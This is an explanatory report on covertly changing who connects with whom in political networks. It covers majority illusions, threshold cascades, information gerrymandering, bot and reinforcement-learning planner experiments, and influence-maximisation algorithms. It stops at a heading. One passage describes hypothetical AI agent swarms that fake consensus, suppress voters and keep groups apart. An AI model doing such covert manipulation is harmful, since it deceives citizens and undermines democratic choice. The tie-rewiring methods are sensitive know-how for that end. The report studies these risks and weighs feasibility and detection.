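# Using AI to change who connects with whom in political networks: feasibility, detection and defence

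## What does it mean to manipulate who connects with whom?

Structural manipulation means covertly adding, cutting, strengthening or weakening ties between people for a political end. Political influence usually works through messages such as speeches, advertisements, news stories and posts, but it can also work through people's connections. The friends people have, the groups they belong to and the accounts they follow do much to determine which allies they meet and which opinions look common to them. Social media companies now run software that suggests many of these connections, and states, parties and firms can join the same networks through their own accounts.

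In a hypothetical town, the council wants to close the local hospital. A tenants' association and a shopkeepers' association both want to keep it open, and both run groups on the same social network. They fell out over parking two years ago, but they would probably campaign together if enough of their members got talking. The network has a people recommender, which suggests whom to follow or befriend and which groups to join. Somebody with access to its code adds a rule that stops it suggesting tenants and shopkeepers to each other. Another rule steers new members of each association towards its angriest members, who are still posting about parking. The person who adds these rules doesn't write, edit or delete any posts. When the council votes, the associations still distrust each other and are running two small campaigns, when they might have run one large one together.

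Real people might not behave as the people in the story do, and only experiments can show how closely they do. But everything in the story is an ordinary part of a social network and has a name.

### Ties, communities and bridges

Researchers call each person or account in a network a node and the link between two of them a tie. A Facebook friendship is a two-way tie, since both people agree to it. A follow on X is one-way, since posts travel from the followed account to the follower. *Ideological Isolation in Online Social Networks* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of computational work on political separation, models the whole network with one-way ties because its focus is whose posts can reach whom. Shared membership of a group is also a tie. The number of ties a node has roughly indicates its reach. A community, such as the tenants' association, is a set of nodes with many ties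 among themselves and few to anyone else.

A few ties matter far more than the rest. *Strong and Weak Ties*, a chapter of Easley and Kleinberg's (2010) textbook on networks, defines a bridge as a tie whose removal would leave no path between its two ends. Bridges are very rare in real life because a longer chain of acquaintances nearly always connects the two people. The chapter therefore also defines a local bridge, a tie whose two ends have no friend in common. If a tenant and a shopkeeper play chess together but share no friends, their tie is a local bridge, and news has few other ways to travel between their two associations.

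Local bridges tend to be weak ties between acquaintances. Easley and Kleinberg describe a study by Onnela and colleagues, which used the call records of a mobile phone company serving about a fifth of a country's population. The team measured the strength of a tie by how many minutes two people spent talking, then deleted ties one at a time. When they began with the strongest ties, the main connected part of the network shrank steadily. When they began with the weakest, it shrank faster and then abruptly broke apart. Although the ties were deleted only in the data, the result suggests that people would take longest to miss the contacts who connect separate groups.

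Two regularities govern how ties form. One is homophily, the tendency of similar people to be connected. Wang and colleagues measure it with the external-internal index, (E − I) / (E + I), where E is the number of ties a group has to outsiders and I is the number of ties among its members. The index runs from −1, when all ties are within the group, to +1, when all ties are to outsiders. If the tenants have 90 ties among themselves and 10 to other people, their score is (10 − 90) / 100, or −0.8.

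Triadic closure is the tendency of friends of friends to become friends. Easley and Kleinberg give three reasons for it. A shared friend gives two people chances to meet and grounds to trust each other. The friend also has a motive to bring them together, since having friends who do not get on is a strain. The usual measure is the clustering coefficient, the share of pairs of a person's friends who are friends with each other. Someone with four friends has six such pairs. If one pair are friends, the coefficient is 1/6, and if two more pairs become friends, it rises to 1/2.

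Because of triadic closure, one new tie between a tenant and a shopkeeper can lead to others without further manipulation. Closure also makes ties within a close group hard to cut, since mutual friends will probably restore them. A local bridge is easier to cut because the two people it connects have, by definition, no mutual friends. Homophily makes manipulation harder to detect, because two groups that a recommender has kept apart look much like two groups that never wanted to meet.

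### The list and the feed

Whom a person follows does not fully determine which posts that person sees. Wang and colleagues use one symbol for the set of accounts whose posts a user could see and another for the user's feed at a given moment. On the Chinese service WeChat the two match closely, because the feed consists mostly of posts by a user's own contacts. Elsewhere a feed algorithm chooses and orders the posts, including some by strangers. X (2026), in the published code of its "For You" feed, describes a mix of posts from accounts the user follows and accounts the user does not follow.

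On the largest Western platforms, content from friends has become a small part of what people see. In the antitrust case *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found that Americans spend 17% of their time on Facebook, and 7% of their time on Instagram, looking at content from friends. Fewer than 15% of the posts in Facebook's main feed are original posts by friends. These figures rest largely on Meta's own exhibits, and Meta had an interest in low figures because the government's case depended on the claim that sharing among friends was a separate market. Even so, the shift away from friends' content is hard to doubt.

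So adding a name to somebody's list may change very little. Early Facebook data reported by Easley and Kleinberg also suggest this. People who listed about 500 friends exchanged messages with 10 to 20 of them and kept up, even passively, with fewer than 50. The data predate 2010 and the numbers will have changed, but a listed tie can still be inactive. However, the court also found that people have shifted their own sharing from public posts to private messages and group chats, where membership determines who sees what. Feeds and ties also affect each other, because the posts people see influence whom they follow next, a link that researchers tested on X in a 2026 experiment.

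### Four levers

Someone who wants to reshape a network can add a tie, cut one, change how much one person sees of another, or insert a false account. *Undermining and Strengthening Social Networks through Network Modification* (2016) models changes in the strength of ties and the removal of people in one mathematical framework, which also accounts for how a network recovers after the intervention. It uses this framework to simulate both weakening a terrorist network by removing members and strengthening ties among entrepreneurs in six developing countries.

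Hata, Lambiotte and colleagues (2025), in *Manipulating Collective Opinion through Social Network Intervention*, point out that a platform could directly weaken a tie by hiding some of a person's posts from followers, or remove it by taking people off the follower list. They observe that earlier research focused on users and bots and largely overlooked the platform's own power to change the network's structure.

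False accounts need separate treatment because a tie to a fake person differs from a new tie between two real people. *Socialbots*, a 2012 magazine article by Hwang, Pearce and Nanis with other contributors, recounts a contest that the Web Ecology Project ran in February 2011. Three teams built programs to win the attention of 500 Twitter users. The winning bot, which posed as a man named James M. Titus and posted pictures of cats, gained 107 followers among the 500 and 198 mentions. Two members of its team wrote that the bots had reshaped the targets' network. That may be true, but the scoring counted only contact with the bot, so the totals don't show whether any two humans among the 500 formed a tie.

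The difference matters when a platform deletes the James M. Titus account, because all of its ties disappear with it. If the account had first introduced a tenant to a furious fellow tenant, their friendship would remain, and neither would have reason to think that anyone had arranged it.

### Who, and to what end

Three kinds of actor can try to change who connects with whom. A platform owner controls the network's code and can change suggestions and feeds for everybody. An outside operator, such as a foreign state, a party or a hired firm, can act only through accounts, invitations and messages. An open campaign also tries to change connections, but under its own name.

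| Lever | Platform owner | Outside operator | Open campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a tie | Suggests two people to each other | Invites both to a group, or introduces them through a false friend | Holds a meeting, knocks on doors |
| Cut a tie | Deletes a follow, or prevents one by never suggesting it | Provokes a quarrel so that one person drops the other | Asks supporters publicly to leave a group |
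| Change how much a tie is seen | Moves a person's posts up or down in followers' feeds | Likes and shares posts from many accounts so that they rise | Asks supporters to share posts |
| Insert a false account | Could do so, but seldom needs to | Uses this as the main way in | Cannot do so and remain open |

The political ends vary more than the means. An operator who wants to persuade an undecided voter can surround them with supporters of one side until that side looks like the majority. To mobilise people, the operator can connect those who would march or vote if they knew that others would. To demobilise them, the operator can keep them apart. The town's hospital campaign is an example of division. Police forces used informers and forged letters to divide political groups long before social media.

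In practice, changing ties alone rarely achieves these ends. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) warn of AI swarms, meaning many AI agents (programs built on language models that act with little supervision) with lasting identities and a common goal. Among other dangers, they say that under certain conditions swarms may create a false appearance of consensus, mobilise or suppress targeted voters, and keep groups apart with tailored accounts of reality. In these scenarios the agents influence people mostly through what they write, but they must join communities and win followers before anyone reads it. A rough way to separate the effect of ties from the effect of messages is to ask whether the outcome would still have changed if every message had stayed the same. In the hospital example it would have, but in most real operations only part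 of the change would still have happened.

### Where organising ends and manipulation begins

Honest organisers also routinely change who knows whom. *Network Interventions* (Valente, 2012), a review of ways to use networks to change behaviour, uses the term "alteration" for adding or removing people, adding or removing links, and rewiring existing links. Its examples include Alcoholics Anonymous, which adds new people to a drinker's circle, and door-to-door drives to get people to vote. In another example, a nine-month study of a consulting firm found two subgroups that did not communicate, and the intervention built links between them so that everyone knew what expertise the whole firm had. This was the reverse of what happened in the hospital case, and everybody was aware of it.

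Structural manipulation differs from such work in three ways. The people whose ties change do not know that anyone is changing them. They are often deceived about who is acting, as when a party's agent poses as a neighbour. The aim is also political, which excludes ordinary product design by a company that wants its users to find more friends and stay longer.

Concealment has the best philosophical support. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define online manipulation as the use of information technology to influence people's decisions covertly, by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. They consider the harm to a person's autonomy deeper than any loss of money. The definition fits a fake neighbour well. It fits a missing suggestion less well, because the manipulator has kept the tenant from hearing of the shopkeepers' group, so the tenant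 makes no decision about it.

Where to draw this line is disputed. Some philosophers deny that manipulation has to be hidden, since a relative can use guilt openly and still succeed. Requiring a political aim also excludes some cases with the same result. A recommender tuned purely to hold people's attention might keep the same two associations apart, and the town would still lose its hospital. That would not count as structural manipulation because nobody intended it, but an outsider who saw only the result could not tell the difference.

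Manipulation is even harder to define when the intentions are good. Wang and colleagues' remedies for ideological isolation include adding ties between opposed camps, removing ties within closed ones and reweighting the rest. Suppose a platform quietly applied these before an election to calm the country down. Some people would call that a public service, and others would question the company's right to do it. The company could easily answer the objection about concealment by announcing what it was doing. People would still disagree about whether reducing division is itself a political aim, and those on the losing side of the election would feel strongly about it.

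### Feasibility and detection

How much people should worry about this kind of manipulation depends on whether it can be done and whether anyone would notice. The answers may well vary with who attempts it.

A platform owner can see the whole network and alter suggestions for every user at once. It can therefore change ties more easily than it can change votes or protests through them. Users may not notice, because they can't see which suggestions were withheld. An outside operator sees only part of the network and needs people's consent each time it wants them to accept a request, join a group or drop a friend. Valente judged that altering a network is probably harder than using the existing one, because people form ties for so many reasons of their own. An outside operator's accounts, invitations and messages also remain in the platform's records.

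Even that trail is not conclusive. Schroeder and colleagues stress that genuine grassroots movements also act in sudden bursts, so accounts that act together may be part of one. The platform can at least examine the trail, but outsiders cannot see the platform's own rules and records unless the company, a court, a regulator or an employee opens them.

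## Can changing the ties alone change what a group does?

Structural manipulation can work only if a group acts differently when its ties change and everything else, including its members' opinions and what they have to say, stays the same. Mathematical models show several ways this can happen, and a handful of experiments with paid volunteers have tested whether real people behave as the models assume.

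### How a minority comes to look like a majority

Suppose nine people run a club, and three of them want to sell its building. Each of the three has a tie to all six of the others, and there are no other ties, so everyone the six are connected to wants to sell. If the six are then introduced to one another and nobody changes their mind, each of them has eight contacts, three of whom want to sell. The share of their contacts who want to sell falls from 100% to 37.5%, which is close to the group's actual share of one in three.

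The fix takes 15 introductions, one for each pair of the six. Introducing each of them to only three of the others would not work, because they would still see three people for selling and three against.

A person is under a majority illusion when the majority among their contacts differs from the majority in the whole network. Lerman, Yan and Wu (2015), in *The Majority Illusion in Social Networks*, gave the effect its name and traced it to the friendship paradox, the fact that most people have fewer friends than their friends have. Popular people turn up in many circles, and their views turn up with them. If a fraction p(k) of the members have k ties each, and the average member has ⟨k⟩ ties, the chance of finding one of them at the end of a randomly chosen tie is

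q(k) = k · p(k) / ⟨k⟩

In the club, the three sellers are a third of the members and have six ties each, while the average member has four. So q = 6 × (1/3) / 4 = 1/2, meaning that a third of the members account for half of all the contacts.

Lerman and colleagues measured how large the illusion can become. They generated networks of 10,000 nodes, in which a few hubs had many ties and many nodes had few, and marked 5% of the nodes as "active", meaning that they held some view or habit. They then rewired the networks by swapping the ends of two ties at a time, which changes who is connected to whom but not how many ties each node has. In the networks with the biggest hubs, between 60% and 80% of nodes could end up with mostly active contacts. The illusion was strongest when the active nodes were the well-connected ones and when hubs had ties mainly to nodes with few ties.

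Real networks allow it too. In a network of links between political blogs, with 20% of the blogs active, as many as 60% to 70% could have mostly active neighbours. *Strong Friendship Paradox in Social Networks* (2024) gives a smaller example, a friendship network of 34 karate club members. If eight particular members hold an unpopular belief, 24 of the other 26 find it among at least half of their friends. In both cases the researchers chose who held the view, so the results show what the shape of a network permits, not what the bloggers or club members believed.

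Venema-Los, Christoff and colleagues (2026), in *Majority Illusions in Large Random Networks*, proved that if views are spread at random across a large random network, the probability that most members are under such an illusion goes to zero as the network grows. In networks with hubs, that probability can approach one when people's views depend on how many ties they have. An operator who wants a small minority to look large therefore needs popular people to hold the view, or the people who hold it to become popular. A platform owner can make them popular by recommending them widely. An outside operator has to win over people who already have a following, or build accounts that acquire one.

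### From seeing to acting

A false majority matters politically only if people act on what they see. Mark Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) is the classic account of how they might. A person's threshold is the number or proportion of others who must act before the benefits of joining in begin to exceed the drawbacks for that person. Granovetter imagined a crowd of 100 with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 starts, which is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join, and so on until all 100 have joined. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the chain would stop after one person, although the two crowds are almost identical on average.

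Everyone in Granovetter's crowd responds to the whole crowd, but people in a network respond to their contacts, so moving a tie can have the same effect as changing a threshold. Suppose five tenants in the town with the threatened hospital are deciding whether to join a march. Ada will march whatever the others do. Ben will march if one of his contacts does, and Cara, Dan and Eve will each march if two of theirs do.

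| Tenant | Marching contacts needed | Contacts at first | Contacts after one tie moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 0 | Ben, Cara | Ben, Cara |
| Ben | 1 | Ada, Cara, Dan | Ada, Dan, Eve |
| Cara | 2 | Ada, Ben, Dan, Eve | Ada, Dan, Eve |
| Dan | 2 | Ben, Cara, Eve | Ben, Cara, Eve |
| Eve | 2 | Cara, Dan | Ben, Cara, Dan |

At first all five march. Ada brings Ben, Ada and Ben bring Cara, Ben and Cara bring Dan, and Cara and Dan bring Eve. Then Ben loses touch with Cara and gets to know Eve instead. There are still seven ties, and everyone is as willing to march as before. But Cara, Dan and Eve now have only one marching contact each, so all three stay at home. Reversing the change would increase the march from two people to five.

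The example assumes we know all five people's thresholds, which nobody would in practice. If Dan needed only one marching contact, all five would march whether or not the tie moved. The outcome is sensitive enough that moving one tie can change it, but that sensitivity also makes the effect hard to predict, for the manipulator as much as for anyone else.

Lerman and colleagues studied a network of 14 nodes, three of them active, and gave every other node a threshold of one half. The whole network eventually became active when the three active nodes were in well-chosen positions, but not when they were elsewhere in the same network. They suggested that small changes in network structure might help to explain sudden shifts such as the Arab Spring, but they did not test this.

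### Information gerrymandering

Ordinary gerrymandering draws district boundaries to concentrate one party's votes where they are wasted. In *Information gerrymandering and undemocratic decisions* (*Nature*, 2019), Stewart, Mosleh and colleagues showed that arranging who sees whose voting intentions can skew a vote in the same way. Their experiment is the most direct test of whether ties alone can swing a vote.

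In one experiment, 2,520 people recruited online played a voter game. Each game lasted four minutes and had 24 players in two parties of 12. Players declared how they intended to vote and could change their minds throughout the game. Each player saw a running poll of a few others and knew that it was only a sample. If a party finished with more than 60% of the votes, its members each earned 2 and their opponents each earned 0.5. If neither party passed 60%, nobody earned anything. Passing 60% took 15 votes, so even a united party needed three people from the other side. A player who expected to lose had a reason to switch, to secure the 0.5 rather than risk earning nothing.

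The researchers changed nothing between conditions except the network that determined who appeared in whose poll and, in some conditions, the presence of bots. To describe these networks they defined a player's influence assortment, a. If s is the share of a player's poll that belongs to the player's own party, then

a = s, when s is more than one half

a = −(1 − s), when s is less than one half

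An evenly split poll counts as zero. The score jumps at one half because the definition assumes that people feel a strong pull towards the majority they see. The influence gap is one party's average score minus the other's.

A gap can arise between parties of equal size. Suppose 12 yellow and 12 purple players each see six others and appear in six polls, so the yellow players make 72 appearances in total. If each yellow player sees four yellows and two purples, that uses 48 of those appearances. The other 24 go to six of the purple players, four each, and the remaining six purple players see only purples. Now 18 of the 24 players see yellow winning by four to two, and purple has wasted much of its influence on six people who would have voted purple anyway. Each yellow player scores 0.67 and the purple players average 0.17, so the gap is 0.5, which is the gap Stewart and colleagues used in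 their experiment.

The favoured party won 57% of the vote on average (95% confidence interval 53% to 60%), and up to 67% in a single game. It also won outright more often than its opponents. In a group of 24, 57% is fewer than two votes more than an even split, but in most national elections a party that moved from 50% to 57% would win comfortably.

| Network | Average vote share of the favoured party | Games that either party won |
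|---|---|---|
| Balanced polls | 48% (neither favoured) | 55% |
| Ties favour one party | 57% | 45% |
| Six bots favour one party | 53% | 18% |
| Both parties see mostly their own side | 51% (neither favoured) | 15% |
| Bots on both sides | 50% (neither favoured) | 0% |

The bots were zealots, which always declared for their own party whatever the polls showed. Six of them, placed where they would distort the most polls, lifted their party to 53%, but it did not win significantly more often than its opponents. Stewart and colleagues call this a small number of zealots, but six players out of 24 is a quarter of the electorate, and few real operators could supply that large a share. The more striking result, in the last column, is that more than four in five games with six bots ended in deadlock, which would suit an operator trying to keep a committee from agreeing.

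The same deadlock occurs when parties copy each other. If yellow gains by gerrymandering, purple's best response is to fill its own members' polls with purples. When both parties do this, neither has an advantage, the group rarely reaches a decision, and both earn less even though each acted sensibly.

To test whether the effect holds in groups larger than 24, the team ran its model of player behaviour on 100,000 large simulated networks in which some members had far more influence than others. The influence gap still predicted the result. Vote shares moved by up to 40 points between parties of equal size, and a party half as large as its rival could win a majority. These figures, the paper's most alarming, come from simulated voters whose behaviour the researchers inferred from four-minute games.

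Stewart and colleagues also looked for influence gaps in real politics. For parliaments they used co-sponsorship, counting a tie when one lawmaker backs another's bill. They found a significant difference in assortment between governing and other parties in six of eight chambers in the Czech Republic, France, Italy and Romania, the exceptions being the Czech and French upper houses. In the US Congress, the Democrats have been strongly assorted since the 1970s, while the Republicans were less so until their assortment began rising sharply in 1994. Online, the gap favoured the Republicans among political blogs in 2004 and in Twitter mentions in 2010, and it favoured the Democrats in the news people consumed before the 2016 election. Many of these gaps were as large as those that moved votes by more than ten points in the game.

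The parliamentary data show that lopsided networks are common, but not that anyone arranged them. Lawmakers choose their own co-sponsors, and homophily alone would produce much of the pattern. The data also do not show that the gaps changed any vote, and the Democrats lost the presidency in 2016 despite having the advantage by this measure.

### How far the game resembles an election

The game's players had a financial reason to desert their party, because a deadlock paid nothing. Voters in a general election gain nothing by joining the likely winner, and no rule cancels the result if the winner gets less than 60%. The players' party was also just a colour they had been assigned a few minutes earlier. They knew only how their six contacts intended to vote, whereas voters can read national polls.

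The game is a better model of decisions in which people want to agree nearly as much as they want to win. Examples are a party choosing a leader, a council forming a coalition and activists settling on one demand. Voters who abandon a favourite candidate because they think the candidate cannot win are in a similar position, if they judge this from their friends and not from polls.

The mechanism works only on people who can be swayed. Stewart and colleagues describe some voters as having a zero-sum outlook, meaning they would rather see deadlock than defeat. These people vote the same way whatever the poll shows, so changing their ties to alter the poll they see doesn't change their votes. The effect persisted in simulations where an extra 20% of players were zero-sum. The proportion might be far higher in a bitterly divided electorate, and the scope for gerrymandering would shrink as more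 voters became zero-sum.

Other experiments on voting in networks support the general finding. Discover's *Motivated minorities win!* describes a 2009 study by Kearns and colleagues, who ran 81 experiments in which 36 people in a virtual network earned money by agreeing on one of two options. Well-connected minorities often got the group to agree on their preferred option. *The Swing Voter's Curse in Social Networks* (2016) studies votes in which one answer is right and only some voters are well informed. In its theoretical model, badly informed experts can gain too much influence when uninformed voters follow whichever expert they happen to hear, and the group may choose worse than if nobody had talked. Two laboratory experiments supported the model's main predictions.

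Later modellers have taken up the idea. *Predicting Voting Outcomes in the Presence of Communities* (2022) extends the voter model to networks with several parties and distinct communities. *On the graph theory of majority illusions* treats Stewart's networks as majority illusions used politically, and notes that they need no hubs, because every player in the game had the same number of contacts. In *Rewiring the Majority* (2026), the aim is to push a population's median opinion across a threshold by changing only the ties. None of these papers adds new evidence about how real voters respond.

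### Bots that only offer ties

In the voter game the experimenters fixed the network, but on a real platform people accept or refuse most of their ties. Shirado and Christakis (2020), in *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups*, tested whether software could change a group's behaviour by offering its members chances to make or cut ties and letting them decide.

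In the experiment, 1,024 people played in 64 groups of 16. Each player started with a dollar and had ties to between four and five others on average. In every round, a player either cooperated with all their contacts, paying 5 cents per contact to give each one 10 cents, or defected, paying and giving nothing. After each round, players saw what their contacts had done, and the software gave a randomly chosen 5% of pairs a chance to make or cut a tie. The game ran for 30 rounds, but players did not know when it would end.

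Without bots, cooperation fell from 65.1% in the opening round to 36.4% in the last. In other groups every player also had one bot among their contacts, and each round the bot could offer its contact one more decision about a tie to another human. The result depended on which ties the bots chose:

- Offers to make or cut ties at random kept cooperation steady, at 67.2% in the first round and 68.1% in the last.
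- Offers to cut ties to people who had just defected raised it from 60.4% to 79.4%.
- Offers to make ties to people who had just cooperated lowered it from 69.9% to 31.7%.

The bots also cooperated in every round, so they might simply have set a good example. Shirado and Christakis ruled this out by testing bots that cooperated but offered no ties. With these bots, cooperation declined much as it did with no bots.

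The game's payoffs suggest why the direction of the offers mattered. A cooperator with four contacts, three of whom cooperate, pays 20 cents and receives 30. If she drops the defector, she pays 15 cents and still receives 30, so her gain per round rises from 10 cents to 15, and the defector loses 10 cents of income. An offer to befriend a cooperator can have the opposite effect, because defectors accept it too. Cooperators gain contacts who take their money and give nothing back, and the cooperators soon stop paying. In the team's analysis, people were less likely to cooperate the more contacts they had, and more likely to cooperate the more of those contacts were cooperating.

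In the failed introductions, the bots suggested helpful people to whoever was nearby, and cooperation more than halved, even though the bots wrote nothing hostile and spread no rumours. At least in a group where people benefit from freeloading, a manipulator might be able to badly weaken a campaign with suggestions that look generous.

Each condition had only eight groups, and the opening rates differed by almost ten points by chance. The groups that improved had started lowest. The rise to 79.4% was statistically significant (p = 0.020), but with so few groups the result needs repeating.

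Another eight groups each had a single bot with five ties. The bot cut its ties to defectors, formed ties with cooperators, and offered those cooperators chances to drop defecting contacts. Once all of a person's contacts were cooperating, it offered to introduce that person to more cooperators. This one bot raised cooperation significantly above the level in the groups without bots. In the later rounds, it made introductions more than half the time, although introductions alone had badly damaged cooperation elsewhere in the study. By then, clusters of cooperators had formed, and a new contact was far less likely to be a defector.

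In an extra condition, players were told which contacts were bots and which offers came from them, and this did not weaken the effect of the offers to cut ties. A player who can see that a contact is defecting has a good reason to drop that contact, whoever suggests it, so labelling bots may be a weak defence when their suggestions also benefit the people who receive them.

More recent work on labels is consistent with this, but it studies bots as partners, not matchmakers. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) grouped three people with a computer player and told some that it was human and others that it was an AI. The group's behaviour predicted how much people cooperated, but the label did not. Jiang (2025) reports three experiments in which 975 people chose whom to play with. Participants who knew which candidates were bots picked them less often at first, then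 came to prefer them as they learned that bots were more generous than people. Harrell and Traeger (2025), in *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions*, found across 4,171 participants that dealing with a bot also affects how people treat the next human they meet.

### A planner that learned to conciliate

The 2020 bots followed rules that their designers had written. In *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning*, McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues (2023), mostly at Google DeepMind, let a program learn its own rules. They used nearly the same game, with 16 players, the same costs and benefits, and 15 rounds. Each round, the program, called a "social planner", used the whole network and everyone's last choice to recommend ties to make or cut. Players could accept or refuse.

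The planner was a neural network built to process graphs. The researchers trained it by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a reward) over as many as 50 million simulated rounds. The simulated players imitated people from earlier groups, including how often they accepted a recommendation. The researchers then tested the planner on real people.

At the start, an average of 69.5% of players cooperated across all the groups. By the last round, 77.7% were cooperating in the 13 groups with the planner, compared with 57.0% in groups given random recommendations and 42.8% in the 11 groups whose ties never changed. Cooperation usually declines, but it rose with the planner.

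The AI almost always recommended ties between cooperators and always recommended cutting ties between defectors. Early in the game it also recommended many ties between cooperators and defectors, but it recommended fewer as the game continued. Defectors ended up at the edge of the network with a few contacts, nearly all of them cooperators. On average, defectors were never poorer than cooperators, so fear of losing money cannot explain why so many of them began to cooperate.

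Because a trained neural network is hard to interpret, McKee and colleagues also tested a simple rule based on its method. The rule recommends cutting a tie between a cooperator and a defector with a probability of 4.8% in the first round and 72.2% in the last. In 14 new groups, it did as well as the neural network. The planner's networks were also unusually dense, so the team checked whether density alone explained the result. Planners that copied the density while ignoring people's choices, or that maximised it, made cooperation fall.

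### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Shirado and Christakis found in 2020 that introducing people to cooperators ruined cooperation, and that separating defectors from cooperators restored it. McKee and colleagues got their best results with a planner that introduced defectors to cooperators. These findings conflict less than they appear to. The 2020 bots that made introductions did nothing else for 30 rounds, so defectors could keep gaining ties to cooperators. The planner made introductions mostly at the beginning, cut every tie between defectors that it could, and withdrew cooperators from defectors who did not start cooperating. Defectors in its networks had few contacts, most of them cooperators, and the 2020 analysis would also predict that defectors in that position start cooperating. The single bot in the 2020 study also combined introductions with cuts, but in the opposite order.

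McKee and colleagues included a condition modelled on the 2020 bots, in which a planner separated defectors from cooperators and then joined cooperators to each other. Cooperation declined over the game and ended at 61.2%, well above the fixed networks but far below the 79.4% reached in 2020. Their version used one planner instead of 16 bots, ran for half as long, and added ties between cooperators, which the 2020 rule did not do. Nobody appears to have rerun the original experiment exactly, so 79.4% is best treated as the upper end of what that method can do.

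In simulations, too, the effects depend on detail. Everall (2023) compared rules for rewiring a simulated society and found that random rewiring produced more cooperation than seven of eight more elaborate algorithms. Fu, Chen and Christakis (2026), in *On the optimal integration of intelligent agents into network systems*, analysed mathematically how bots affect a network of people facing a similar dilemma. A moderate number of bots helps cooperators survive, but a larger number hinders them. In the networks they simulated, the best share was high, between 40% and 50% of all nodes. Because these bots influence neighbours but do not offer ties, the study is a theoretical companion to the 2020 experiment and cannot confirm it.

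### From paid games to politics

These experiments show that changing ties can change what a group does even when its members stay the same. How much of this carries over to politics depends on conditions that the experimenters supplied and a manipulator might lack.

The experimental groups were small. In a group of 16, one moved tie involves an eighth of the members. The voter game had 24 players per game and the Kearns experiments had 36, while the results for networks of thousands come from simulation or proof. The 2020 bots also raised the share of pairs who received an offer each round from 5% to 16%. Among 16 people, that is about 19 offers a round, or more than one each. A social network that sent suggestions at that rate would annoy its users.

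Money can bias the results in either direction. A few cents is a weak motive compared with loyalty, fear or a ten-year friendship, and the players were anonymous strangers with no history to make them hesitate before cutting a tie. But money also made it obvious what each contact was worth, while in a campaign it is often unclear who is contributing.

Changing the ties may have the most effect when people can see each other's behaviour. Players saw what each of their contacts had done in the last round, and the voter game showed them a live count of intentions. Marching, signing a petition or putting up a poster is visible in much the same way, but a vote in a secret ballot is not. A rewired network could affect that vote only through what people tell each other about their intentions, and they may lie or keep quiet.

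*AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (Huq, Claggett and Shirado, 2025) reports an experiment that used real political disagreements instead of a game. In sessions of four three-minute rounds, 711 Americans discussed contested topics, such as the teaching of sexuality in schools, in small chat groups that they were free to leave. Some participants received AI message suggestions that took account of the other members' views, and their groups became less segregated by opinion over the rounds. Suggestions based on each person's own stance left segregation largely unchanged. The experiment does not test the effect of changing ties alone, because the software altered messages and the ties changed as a result. It does show that strangers will regroup over politics within minutes, even when their choice of group does not affect what they earn, and that a modest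 intervention can influence whom they choose to talk to.

The last condition is how people are offered a change in their ties. In all the games with changing ties, trusted software put the choice on the player's screen, and in the 2020 game one side could form a tie without asking the other. A platform owner is in almost the same position, since its people recommender already makes such offers. McKee's planner, which saw every tie and every choice, is a reasonable small-scale model of a platform owner. An outside operator can't put the choice on anyone's screen this way, and the person who receives its invitation can wonder who is asking and why.

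## Can a computer work out which ties to change?

Among 1,000 people there are 499,500 pairs, and more than 10^50 ways to pick ten pairs to connect or separate. Nobody can try them all, so a manipulator needs a quick way to find good changes. Computer scientists first solved the easier problem of choosing who should start spreading a message. Some of what they learned carries over to choosing ties, but much does not.

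### Choosing whom to start with

*Maximizing the Spread of Influence through a Social Network* (Kempe, Kleinberg and Tardos, 2003) studies influence maximisation, the problem of choosing which k people a campaign should persuade first to set off the largest spread. In its independent cascade model, each newly persuaded person gets one chance to persuade each contact, with a fixed probability of success. The process stops when a round produces no new converts.

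Finding the best k people is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case quickly, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. Kempe and colleagues therefore used a greedy algorithm:

1. Begin with an empty starting group.
2. For each person outside the group, simulate the spread many times (they used 10,000 runs) and estimate how many extra people the message would reach if that person joined.
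3. Add the person with the largest gain.
4. Repeat until the group has k members.

Suppose Rosa has four followers. Sam has three, all of whom also follow Rosa. Tess has two, who follow nobody else. The followers have no followers of their own, and a post has a 50% chance of persuading each follower.

| Person | Followers | People persuaded if chosen first | Extra people persuaded if added after Rosa |
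|---|---|---|---|
| Rosa | 4 | 1 + 4 × ½ = 3 | – |
| Sam | 3, shared with Rosa | 1 + 3 × ½ = 2.5 | 1 + 3 × ¼ = 1.75 |
| Tess | 2, her own | 1 + 2 × ½ = 2 | 2 |

The algorithm picks Rosa and then Tess, who together persuade five people on average. The two most popular people, Rosa and Sam, would persuade only 4.75. Sam adds less once Rosa is chosen because she already has an even chance of persuading each of his followers.

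This pattern, in which a person adds less to a larger group than to a smaller one, is called diminishing returns. Kempe and colleagues proved that it holds on every network in their model. They imagined tossing the coin for each tie before the message starts, leaving some ties open and the rest blocked. The starting group then reaches everyone it can along open ties. A new starter adds only the people the group could not already reach, and a larger group leaves fewer of them.

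The guarantee follows from diminishing returns. At any stage, adding all k members of the best possible group would close the gap between the algorithm's spread and the best possible spread. At least one of them would close at least 1/k of that gap alone, and the algorithm always picks someone at least that good. After k picks, the remaining gap is at most (1 − 1/k)^k of the original, which is never more than 37%. The greedy algorithm therefore achieves at least 63% of the best possible spread, apart from a small error from the simulations.

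Kempe and colleagues tested the algorithm by simulating how influence spreads through a network of 10,748 physicists linked by joint papers. In one version of the simulation, it reached about 18% more people than choosing the physicists with the most ties, and over 40% more than choosing those with the shortest paths to everyone else. The best-connected physicists often knew each other, so many of those picks added little to the total reached.

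In that version, each person acted once the share of their contacts who had acted reached a threshold. The 63% guarantee holds if the thresholds are random and the campaign knows only their probabilities. It fails if each person has a fixed threshold, as the five tenants deciding whether to march did. One marching contact wasn't enough to make Dan march, but a second was, so the second had more effect than the first. Kempe and colleagues proved that with fixed thresholds, no fast method can guarantee any useful fraction of the best result unless P = NP, which would mean that fast methods exist for a large class of problems thought to be hard.

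### Choosing ties instead

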